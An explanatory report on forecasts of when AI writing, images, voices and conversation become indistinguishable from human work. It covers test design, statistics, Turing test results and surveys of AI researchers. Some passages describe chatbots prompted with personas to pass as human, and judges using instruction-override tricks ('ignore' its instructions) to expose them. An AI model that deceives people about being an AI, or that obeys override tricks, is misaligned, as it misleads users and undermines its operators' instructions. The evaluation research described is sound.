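# Forecasts of when AI output becomes indistinguishable from human work, and how they turned out

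## What does it mean to say that AI work cannot be told from human work?

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted when machine conversation would become indistinguishable from a person's, and others have since made similar forecasts for writing, pictures, speech, video and computer code. Comparing these forecasts with what happened takes care because "indistinguishable" can mean several things. In the sense that an experiment can test, AI work is indistinguishable from human work when a stated kind of judge, under stated conditions, cannot tell the two apart better than by guessing. The judge may be a member of the public, an expert or a program.

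Anyone checking a forecast such as "By 2030 nobody will be able to tell" would first have to choose the judges, and that choice could decide the answer. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 experiments from 2025 and 2026. In one, two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy course picked out AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. In another, 17 people who read personal statements for a medical school were right 56% of the time.

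The checker also has to decide what the judges see, and for how long. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, showed AI images and real photographs to tens of thousands of website visitors and randomly varied the viewing time. Accuracy on the AI images was 72% after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. The researchers had chosen those images for their realism from a pool of more than 3,000. When they reran 39 of the prompts and kept every image, the hand-picked images were harder to spot than 84% of the unpicked ones. So a forecaster who judges a program by its best images and a critic who judges it by typical ones can disagree and both be right. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, judges caught more synthetic pictures of a familiar person when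 they could compare them with two real photographs of that person.

The result of a test can also depend on whether the judges are warned that an AI may be involved. Ramos describes a small chat experiment in which people who knew that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned. Researchers call a test adversarial when the judges know that an AI may be present and actively try to expose it. People mostly don't do this in daily life. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested something closer to everyday conditions. Some viewers watched a set of videos that might or might not include a deepfake (a synthetic or altered recording of a real person), and were asked only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary.

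The last omission is how common the fakes are. This affects how people judge. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs, participants made more errors on whichever kind of ID was rarer, matching or mismatched. It also affects how likely an accusation is to be right. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector (a program that labels content as human-made or AI-made) that flags 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays come from AI, it flags about 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays come from AI, 95% of the same detector's flags are right.

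### Five standards

Forecasts and experiments have used at least five standards of "cannot tell", which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

The weakest standard requires only that a machine fool some stated share of judges. Turing's 1950 forecast set that share at 30%. A machine can meet such a standard even when most judges identify its work correctly, as *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) shows with art. Judges saw pairs of pictures, one by a person and one by a machine, and picked out the machine's picture in 75% of cases. They did better than the 50% expected from guessing on four of the five pairs, and clearly exceeded Turing's threshold of 70% correct on two.

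A stricter standard requires untrained judges to score at chance level, meaning the 50% they would get by guessing when human and AI items are equally common. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) write this as an inequality in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*: the judge's probability of a right answer is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small allowance that the tester sets. They devised it for AI models that imitate one another, but it fits human judges as well. They also point out that an imitation has to be indistinguishable to some judge. A result of this kind therefore depends on the judges as much as on the machine.

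A still stricter standard requires experts in the material, such as forensic examiners, editors or radiologists, to score at chance. A near-chance average among the public does not show that this standard is met, because it can hide a few accurate judges. If 95 out of 100 judges guess and the other five are always right, the group averages 52.5%, which looks like guessing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) checks for this by calculating each participant's own score.

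The fourth standard is that no detector can tell AI work from human work. Programs can be much better at this than people. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected short answers that people and the language model GPT-5 gave to questions about stories. Human judges who had to pick the person's answer out of a pair did only slightly better than guessing. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated the two kinds of answer with 92.5% accuracy.

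Nobody can establish the detector standard just by trying detectors, since a better one may come along. Mitropolsky and colleagues define a version that covers every possible judge and concede that there is no good way to test it. (Theory does set a limit from the other side: as Schnell explains, even a perfect detector must sometimes err if the same text could have come from either source.)

The fifth standard is that the work can replace a person's in use. A client commissions a translation, a program or a voice-over, uses it, and has no more cause to send it back than if a competent person had made it. This standard is usually harder to meet than the other four because the work has to hold up over a whole job. However, work can meet it and still be recognisable as machine-made, as when listeners recognise a synthetic narrator at once but are content with it. Work can also fail it without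 being detected, since an essay that no reader can identify as machine-made may be wrong from start to finish. Whose work the machine is matching also matters. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a program that imitates beginners learning to code, including their mistakes, so it would not replace a programmer even if it succeeded.

### One at a time or side by side

Experimenters have two main ways to test whether judges can tell AI work from human work. In yes/no judging, the judge sees one item and calls it real or fake. In side-by-side choice, the judge sees one of each and picks the fake (or the real one).

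A yes/no answer depends on both what the judge can perceive and how readily the judge calls something fake. Judges are often reluctant to do so. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, told participants that some of the faces and voices were synthetic, but the participants still leaned towards "real" for both. Side-by-side choice removes most of this bias, because a judge who must pick one item from each pair cannot call both real.

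In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used both designs with the same kinds of face. Some of their judges were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. When judges saw faces one at a time, without training, the super-recognisers called 41% of the synthetic faces fake, and two groups of ordinary judges called 31% and 30% fake. When judges chose between two faces, the super-recognisers were right 54% of the time, which Gray and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing, and both ordinary groups were right 42% of the time.

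That 42% is significantly below chance, so it is weaker evidence that the work is indistinguishable than 50% would be. A group that is reliably wrong is picking up some real difference and reading it backwards, and anyone who reversed its answers would be right 58% of the time. The same thing happens in the Turing test, where a judge holds a text conversation and must decide who is human. In the three-party form, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges in this form chose GPT-4.5, prompted to take on a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. The machine fooled the judges, but in the strict sense it was still distinguishable from the people it was up against, because it seemed more human than they did.

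In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, judges saw one answer from a machine and one from a person side by side. They did better when asked to find the machine's answer than when asked to find the person's, even though identifying one also identifies the other.

### Why half the fakes is not chance

Two rates describe the performance of a judge who answers yes or no to whether each item is AI work. The detection rate is the share of AI items that the judge correctly calls AI. The false-alarm rate (also called the false-positive rate) is the share of human items that the judge wrongly calls AI. Reports often make the mistake of giving only the detection rate and comparing it with 50%.

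Suppose judges see 100 genuine photographs and 100 fakes, and call 20 of the genuine ones fake. If the fakes were perfect, differing in no way from genuine photographs, the judges would call 20% of them fake too. A 20% detection rate is therefore what these judges would get by guessing. If they catch 50% of the fakes, they are telling the two apart fairly well.

Balanced accuracy puts the two rates together. It is the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine items that the judge correctly passes:

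balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 100% − false-alarm rate) / 2

| Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | Balanced accuracy | What is going on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The judges are guessing |
| 50% | 20% | 65% | The judges can partly tell |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | The fakes pass exactly as genuine items do |
| 10% | 20% | 45% | The fakes pass more easily than genuine items |

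Balanced accuracy also keeps a judge from scoring well just because fakes are rare. If 1% of items are fake, a judge who calls everything real is right 99% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Detection rates from real experiments can mislead when they are read without the false-alarm rate. The people who judged coding sessions for *BEAGLE* called 43% of the AI sessions AI, which the write-up treats as worse than chance. But they also called 38% of the real students' sessions AI, so their balanced accuracy was 52.8%, slightly above chance. The super-recognisers in the experiment by Gray and colleagues scored 41%, also below chance, but they called real faces fake at nearly the same rate, so their true ability to tell was close to zero. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, report that after five minutes of chat, judges took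 GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real humans for human 67% of the time. The 54% alone looks like guessing, but the detection rate of 46% and false-alarm rate of 33% give a balanced accuracy of 56.5%, so the judges could tell slightly better than chance, despite the paper's title.

Some judges, and nearly all detectors, give a score instead of a yes or no. These scores are usually summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a random AI item gets a more AI-like score than a random human item. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three AI essays score 80, 60 and 40, and three human essays score 70, 30 and 20. The AI essay scores higher in seven of the nine possible AI-human pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. The AUROC does not depend on the cutoff above which an item is called AI, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But a teacher has to choose a cutoff,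 and a detector with a good AUROC can still flag many human essays as AI at that cutoff.

### Failing to beat chance and being at chance

In 17 of the 30 experiments that Ramos reviewed, the researchers were not convinced that people could beat chance. Such conclusions are often based on accuracy that was "not significantly better than guessing". This means that the researchers looked for a difference and did not find one, which can easily happen with a small sample. Suppose 20 judges give one answer each and would be right 65% of the time in the long run. The usual test requires at least 15 right answers to rule out guessing, and the judges would fall short of that in about three studies out of four. One of the 17 experiments, on half-marathon training plans, had six judges, and Ramos puts their accuracy at 67%.

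Even with a larger sample, a single answer can decide whether a result counts as statistically significant. In *BEAGLE*, 71 people made 852 judgments and got 450 right, or 52.8%. The p-value, the probability of scoring at least that well by pure guessing, was 0.053. *BEAGLE* reports the result as not significant because the customary cut-off is 0.05. One more right answer would have brought the p-value below 0.05.

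An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin, say five percentage points either side of 50%, and starts from the assumption that the judges' true accuracy lies outside it. The data then have to overturn that assumption on both sides, by showing that accuracy is below 55% and that it is above 45%. In practice the researcher works out a 90% confidence interval for the accuracy and checks that all of it falls between 45% and 55%. (It is 90% and not the more familiar 95% because each of the two tests runs at the 5% level.)

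*WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with software bugs. Two AI models judged 700 pairs of code changes, each pair with one bug from a project's real history and one planted by an AI agent. The judges picked the historical bug as the more realistic in 51.6% and 52.1% of cases, and both intervals fell inside the margin. As a check that many such studies would benefit from, Qi and colleagues also added clumsy, unnecessary code to some of the planted bugs. The judges were then right in 92% and 84.5% of cases, so the near-chance result did not come from judges who could never tell the difference.

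In the same study, the first judge also looked at code changes one at a time and scored 51.7%, with an interval from 50.1% to 53.4%. That interval excludes 50% and lies inside the margin, so the judge did better than guessing, but by an amount that Qi and colleagues had decided in advance was too small to matter. With enough data, a result will often be both statistically significant and too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, had more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough for a trivial effect to count as significant. It therefore reports the tightest margin around chance that the data support, so that readers can decide whether it is tight enough.

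The price of an equivalence test is sample size. To show that accuracy is within five points of 50%, testing at the 5% level and with an 80% chance of success (the test's power) if the judges really are guessing, a researcher needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857

or about 860 independent judgments. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from the 80% power, with the remaining 20% risk split between the two sides. The 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 50%, and the 0.05 is the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number. If the judges are in truth right 52% of the time, the researcher needs roughly 1,700 judgments to reach the same power.

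Independence also matters, because twelve answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of twelve people. The 852 judgments for *BEAGLE*, twelve per person, therefore carry less information than 852 independent ones. *BEAGLE* does pass an equivalence test, but with a wider margin that would also allow an unbiased judge who was right about 56% of the time. An equivalence test on a group average also cannot rule out that a few experts can tell the difference. The imagined group with five perfect judges in a hundred averages 52.5%, so with enough judgments it would pass a test with a five-point margin.

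### Scoring a dated forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has resolution criteria, which are written rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. The imagined forecast might count as true if, by 31 December 2030, at least 1,000 untrained adults have each judged one item that was not hand-picked, and the 90% interval for their accuracy lies between 45% and 55%. The judges would know that half the items are AI-made and could take as long as they liked. A sceptic could object to any of these conditions, but the forecaster and the sceptic would have that disagreement before the result was known.

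Forecasters often give a median. One person's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening, not the year in which they expect it. A group's median is the middle answer, and the individual answers can be spread very widely around it. A forecaster whose median is 2030 may have been reasonable even if the event happens in 2026 or has still not happened in 2035, since a good set of medians should turn out too early about half the time and too late about half the time.

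The usual score for a probability is the Brier score. On a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and over many questions one takes the average. A forecaster who gave 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. This has an awkward consequence for medians. "Will it happen by the median date?" is by definition a 50% forecast, so it earns 0.25 whatever happens, and to learn whether the forecaster knew anything one needs other points on the curve, such as the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance.

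The score also depends on which standard the resolution criteria adopt. Suppose the forecaster gave 70% to "people will be unable to tell by 2030", and in 2030 untrained judges do no better than chance while forensic examiners are right 80% of the time. If the criteria refer to the public, the forecast scores 0.09, much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If they refer to experts, it scores 0.49, which is much worse.

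## What was forecast for conversation, and when did machines pass?

Turing (1950) predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that by about 2000, computers would imitate people well enough to fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Turing's game starts with a man and a woman, and the man tries to convince the interrogator that he is the woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The pass mark is therefore the interrogator's error rate with the man, although many people have since treated it as 30%. Turing attached no time limit to this criterion, and he expected a machine to need much longer to meet it. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 1952 he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine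 passed.

Thirty per cent is a low mark. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges picked ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time, even though ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that works by spotting keywords and repeating the user's own phrases. Its score might have been lower in 2000, because a number of judges chose it for seeming sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI, and few people in 2000 would have had that expectation.

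### The bet on 2029

In 1990, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test in about 2020, and he later moved the date to 2029, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. In 2002 he bet on 2029 against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who thought computers lacked the necessary understanding of subtle human experiences and emotions. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

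Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee with one member for each bettor and one from the middle ground chooses three judges, along with three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with all three people, for two hours apiece, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The contestants may invent their life stories. The computer then has to pass two tests:

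- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

If a computer passes both before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

A session consists of at least three trials, and the rules do not settle how many the computer has to pass. The number required could decide the bet, because luck plays a large part with only three judges. Suppose a computer is indistinguishable from the people, so each judge ranks the four contestants at random and calls the lowest one the machine. Across all possible rankings, the computer passes a trial 9 times in 16 (56%). It would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, but all three only 18%.

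The forecasting site Metaculus combines probabilities from many people. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked whether Kurzweil's side would win the bet, and in October 2025 the combined answer of 525 forecasters was 85%. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), also on Metaculus, asks for a date. That same month, its 175 forecasters had a median of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies not much more than an even chance by the end of 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% unless forecasters think the long test is much harder than the one in the bet.

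Around the end of 2021, two people on an internet forum argued about whether chatbots would pass as human by 2026. One predicted that no chatbot would pass a strong adversarial test of the kind in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, though chatbots would pass weaker ones. The other thought the length of the conversation mattered most, and expected chatbots to fool competent judges for at least half an hour.

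### Early claims

In 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test competition and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The organisers used Turing's 70% figure as the pass mark. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which, as Temtsin and colleagues point out, may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

Kurzweil rejected this news, though he had more reason than most to welcome it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The Reading test also gave judges far less evidence than the one he had agreed with Kapor. They had five minutes with a supposed child writing in a foreign language, instead of two hours with a contestant who had to seem at least as human as most of the adults in the test.

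Language models did better than Eugene Goostman in a much larger test. In 2023 Jannai and colleagues ran an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model playing a character. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot. The bots therefore fooled people 40% of the time, which is above Turing's 30%. But players must have been right more than 68% of the time about human partners, so even in two minutes they could tell the difference fairly often, with a balanced accuracy above 64%.

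### A test on Turing's own terms

Temtsin and colleagues wanted to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier researchers had. They ran 37 games in which a judge at a New Zealand university chatted with a person and GPT-4-Turbo, and 37 more in which a judge chatted with a man pretending to be a woman and a real woman. The games had no time limit. To keep out people with relevant expertise, they excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games with the machine.

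The judges identified the machine in 36 of the 37 games. They identified the man in only 16 of 37 (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing. The machine failed badly by Turing's criterion, because judges were wrong far more often when a man was pretending.

These games were longer than most. The median game lasted 12 minutes with the machine and 24 with the man, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues argue that the usual five-minute limit comes from a misreading of Turing and keeps judges from examining the contestants properly. However, game length did not predict whether the judge was right, so their data don't show that more time would have helped judges in other studies.

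The model's instructions may matter more. GPT-4-Turbo had to pose as a student at the university, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, and make frequent grammatical errors. Formal but ungrammatical language is odd for a student in a chat, and the judges may have noticed.

### The 2025 result

Jones and Bergen released the first version of their three-party test in March 2025 and published a fuller version in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each judge held both chats on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. Participants took turns as judge and human contestant.

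GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background, such as recent news. The longer set added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Prompting a model to bring out its best performance is called elicitation.

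The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

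The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, GPT-4.5 still exceeded Turing's 30%, although judges correctly identified it as a machine nearly two-thirds of the time. ELIZA's scores show that the judges were paying attention, so careless guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's high scores.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or used a standard trick for breaking a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen caution that these tactics may not have helped, since the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no more accurate than the rest.

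Some critics thought five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games in which everybody had to talk for the full 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The judges sent and received nearly three times as many messages as before but still did no better than chance against either language model.

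That does not establish that the judges were at chance. LLaMa won 84 of its 151 longer games, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 49% to 62%, too wide to pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. But most of that interval is above 50%, where judges pick the machine as the human more often than they pick the real person, so the result gives little support to the idea that judges can tell which is which.

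Jones and Bergen did not run the man–woman game, so they did not test Turing's criterion directly. If Temtsin and colleagues' figure also held for their judges, a man would fool them about 57% of the time, and GPT-4.5's 73% would be enough to pass. This comparison is rough because the two groups of judges differed in country, setting and time allowed.

### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The researchers preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance. In May 2026, 36 judges each questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit. Seventeen were right about which was the human, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

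Judges most often began by studying the language. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, and perhaps when they probed for the known limits of language models.

Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona instructions. They gave it the same description of the experiment that the participants received, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes, though the newer model Segersven and Henttonen used seems to have done so.

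The Finnish result is weaker evidence than the American one because the sample is small. Of the 33 judges who decided, 17 were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The questioning was also less thorough than the length of the games suggests, since the average judge asked only about five questions in a game of 30 to 100 minutes.

### Can programs do better as judges?

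In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave language models and detectors 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested whether they could identify which chat in each pair had a human contestant. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, was right in 89%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%.

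The persona made the machine harder for language models to detect, much as it had for people. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the machine had a persona, and the human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because slang and a shy manner do not remove the patterns it looks for. It did poorly on ELIZA (59%), which isn't a language model and produces text unlike what GPTZero learned to detect. Both of the leading language models recognised ELIZA every time.

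So even the chats that fooled people were distinguishable from human chats by the detector standard. Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on text from those models. Their advantage might shrink against newer models.

Language models look much worse as judges in some other studies. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the chatbots mistook humans for AIs, because they may have tended to call everyone human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) tested group chats among several people and several AIs. The models recognised most of the humans but had trouble identifying the AIs, which is some sign of the same tendency. Hager and colleagues'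 side-by-side design removes most of it, which may explain part of the difference in results.

### How the forecasts did

The forecasts set different tests, so each needs its own verdict.

| Forecast | What had to happen | Verdict in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, judges are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Too early, by 14 years if Eugene Goostman counts and by about 25 if not |
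| Turing, 1952 | No machine passes for at least 100 years | Probably wrong, by more than 25 years |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A machine passes in about 2020 | Too early by at least five years |
| Kurzweil against Kapor, 2002 | A machine passes the two-hour test before the end of 2029 | Open |
| Barnett's question, 85% in 2025 | Kurzweil's side succeeds before 2030 | Open; the Brier score will be 0.02 or 0.72 |
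| Metaculus, median May 2029 | A machine passes a long, informed, adversarial test | Open |
| Forum sceptic, about 2021 | By 2026 chatbots pass weak tests but no strong one | Right about the weak tests, and apparently about the strong one |
| Forum optimist, about 2021 | By 2026 chatbots fool competent judges for half an hour | Partly right, if the Finnish judges count as competent |

Turing expected machines to pass the easy version of his test about a generation earlier than they did, and the hard version at least a generation later than they seem to have. The second result is uncertain because the one experiment that included his man–woman comparison used a model that failed. Someone who insists on that comparison can say that no machine has yet passed.

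Whether a forecast comes true can depend heavily on what people choose to test. The forum sceptic correctly predicted that no chatbot would pass a strong test by 2026, but as far as the public record shows, nobody gave a leading chatbot such a test.

### Failed, or never run?

The open forecasts concern the Kapor–Kurzweil test, but nobody appears to have put a current model through anything like it. Jones and Bergen leave conversations of an hour or more, expert judges and cash incentives to future work. A model did fail in the untimed games run by Temtsin and colleagues, but it was an older model and its prompt was probably poor. The evidence on how a current model would do is therefore indirect.

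Some of the evidence favours the machines. Neither extending the conversation from five minutes to 15 nor familiarity with chatbots was enough for the judges to succeed. But the tactics associated with accurate judgments are easy to teach, and an informed judge would have time to use all of them in two hours. A long interview also gives a model more chances to contradict its invented life story. Specialist knowledge may help judges too. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

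The test is also harder when the judges know the person being imitated. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of private messages to build a system that would impersonate one of themselves. That person's friends and colleagues chatted with both the person and the system for up to ten minutes, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. That is more than half, but with so few rounds it could easily be luck.

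Cost is not much of an obstacle to running the strict test, since a session of three trials would need only 72 hours of interviewing. But under the rules of the bet, whoever calls for an early session has to find the money for it, and Kapor's side has no reason to want one.

A more serious obstacle is that someone has to supply a machine set up to pass. AI companies train their chatbots to work as assistants, and a chatbot given no instructions would fail by admitting that it is an AI. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* suggests that training for safety and against deception may also leave recognisable cues in how models write. In its group chats, the AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'.

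If companies keep training models this way, their ordinary products could continue to fail Turing tests however capable they become. Those failures would be weak evidence of what the same models could do if somebody wanted them to pass. The persona that took GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73% was a set of written instructions that needed no retraining, and ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions. Jones and Bergen say developers could also build in the behaviour through further training.

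A forecast that a machine will pass by 2029 is therefore partly a forecast that someone will prepare and enter one. If no machine has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins, even if the only reason is that nobody prepared a good contestant. The rules do provide for a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil's side can choose the computer.

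## How well did surveys of AI researchers date these thresholds?

Turing and Kurzweil made forecasts about conversation. The most detailed forecasts for songs, essays, voices and code come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a Californian research group, began the series with its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which it repeated in 2022 and 2023. Another team ran a variant in 2019. The surveys reused many questions, so we can check how the predicted dates changed as well as whether they were right.

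### Who answered, and what they dated

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them answered. In 2022, 738 researchers from the same two conferences answered, about 6% of whom had also taken part in 2016. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered it, or 15% of those contacted.

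Respondents estimated when various tasks (32 in the 2016 survey) would become feasible for AI. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Six of the tasks involve passing for a person or matching a person's work. The table gives the year by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance that each would be feasible.

| What AI had to do | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
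| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a passage aloud so that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 or earlier |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift | 2026 | 2027 | By 2028 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier |
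| Write concise, readable Python code for a simple algorithm, from a specification and examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2046 | 2032 | About 2030 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 2022 | 2027 | Between 2027 and 2030 |

The recording has to fool an expert, while the telephone system only has to replace a person in practice.

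The 2023 column is less exact than the others because Grace and colleagues plot most of their dates without listing them. They give 2028 for the song, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports about four years for the song and seven for the best-seller. The other entries follow from the order of the tasks in the plot. The 2023 dates also combine answers to two differently worded questions, while the earlier dates come from a single wording.

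Each date rests on the answers of about 22 people, fewer than the size of the survey suggests. Respondents in 2016 each saw four of the 32 tasks, and only half of them answered in the form that the table uses.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe the 2019 variant of the survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They surveyed 296 researchers from the same two conferences and matched 49 respondents to their own answers from 2016. This time they asked when somebody would achieve a task and make the result public, which is easier to check than when the task would be feasible. The change should have made the dates later, since a laboratory may be able to do something for years before it does it publicly. But 13 of the 18 comparable dates moved earlier, and the forecast for an AI-written best-seller was 2034.

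### Two gradings of the 2016 panel

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks in February 2023. He used the panel's forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and allowed one more year for a laboratory to do the work. He estimated that the panel expected about nine tasks to be achieved by then, and ten were. The panel's Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse, at about 0.27, if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been two-thirds as far away.

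A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, but only slightly better than the 0.22 that comes from giving every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32). The panel was therefore good at judging how many tasks AI would manage, but gained little from its views on which ones. Those views still had some value, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore assigned the same forecasts to the tasks at random. His method probably understates the panel's skill a little, because it rounds most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

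In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) compared the panel's median years with the years in which AI first managed each task. He counted six medians that were too early and six that were too late, the even split one hopes for from medians. By the dates in his table, eight were too early and six too late, which is still fairly even. He was impressed, and said he would have been in awe of the panel if he had not seen the second survey.

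He judged that AI had managed nine of the tasks by June 2023, and the 2022 panel had predicted later dates for all nine. For eight of them, the panel had given less than a 10% chance of success by then. AI had already managed three of the nine before the survey opened. For example, a poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the panel expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

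Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something AI could already do, and so thought the tasks were more demanding than the questions described. To check this, Alexander looked at five tasks that AI first managed with ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the survey closed. AI could not yet do these tasks during the survey, but respondents still put them between four and ten years away.

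Both gradings depend on judgement calls about what AI had done. In an earlier check, Zhang and colleagues found that the 2016 answers implied about four milestones would be reached by January 2022. They counted two that had been. One was beating professional testers at Atari games, which both later graders marked as not yet done.

### The disputed essay

The graders also disagree about the history essay. Alexander dates it to 2023, exactly the year the 2016 panel gave, and treats the forecast as a remarkable success. Levermore marks the essay as not yet achieved.

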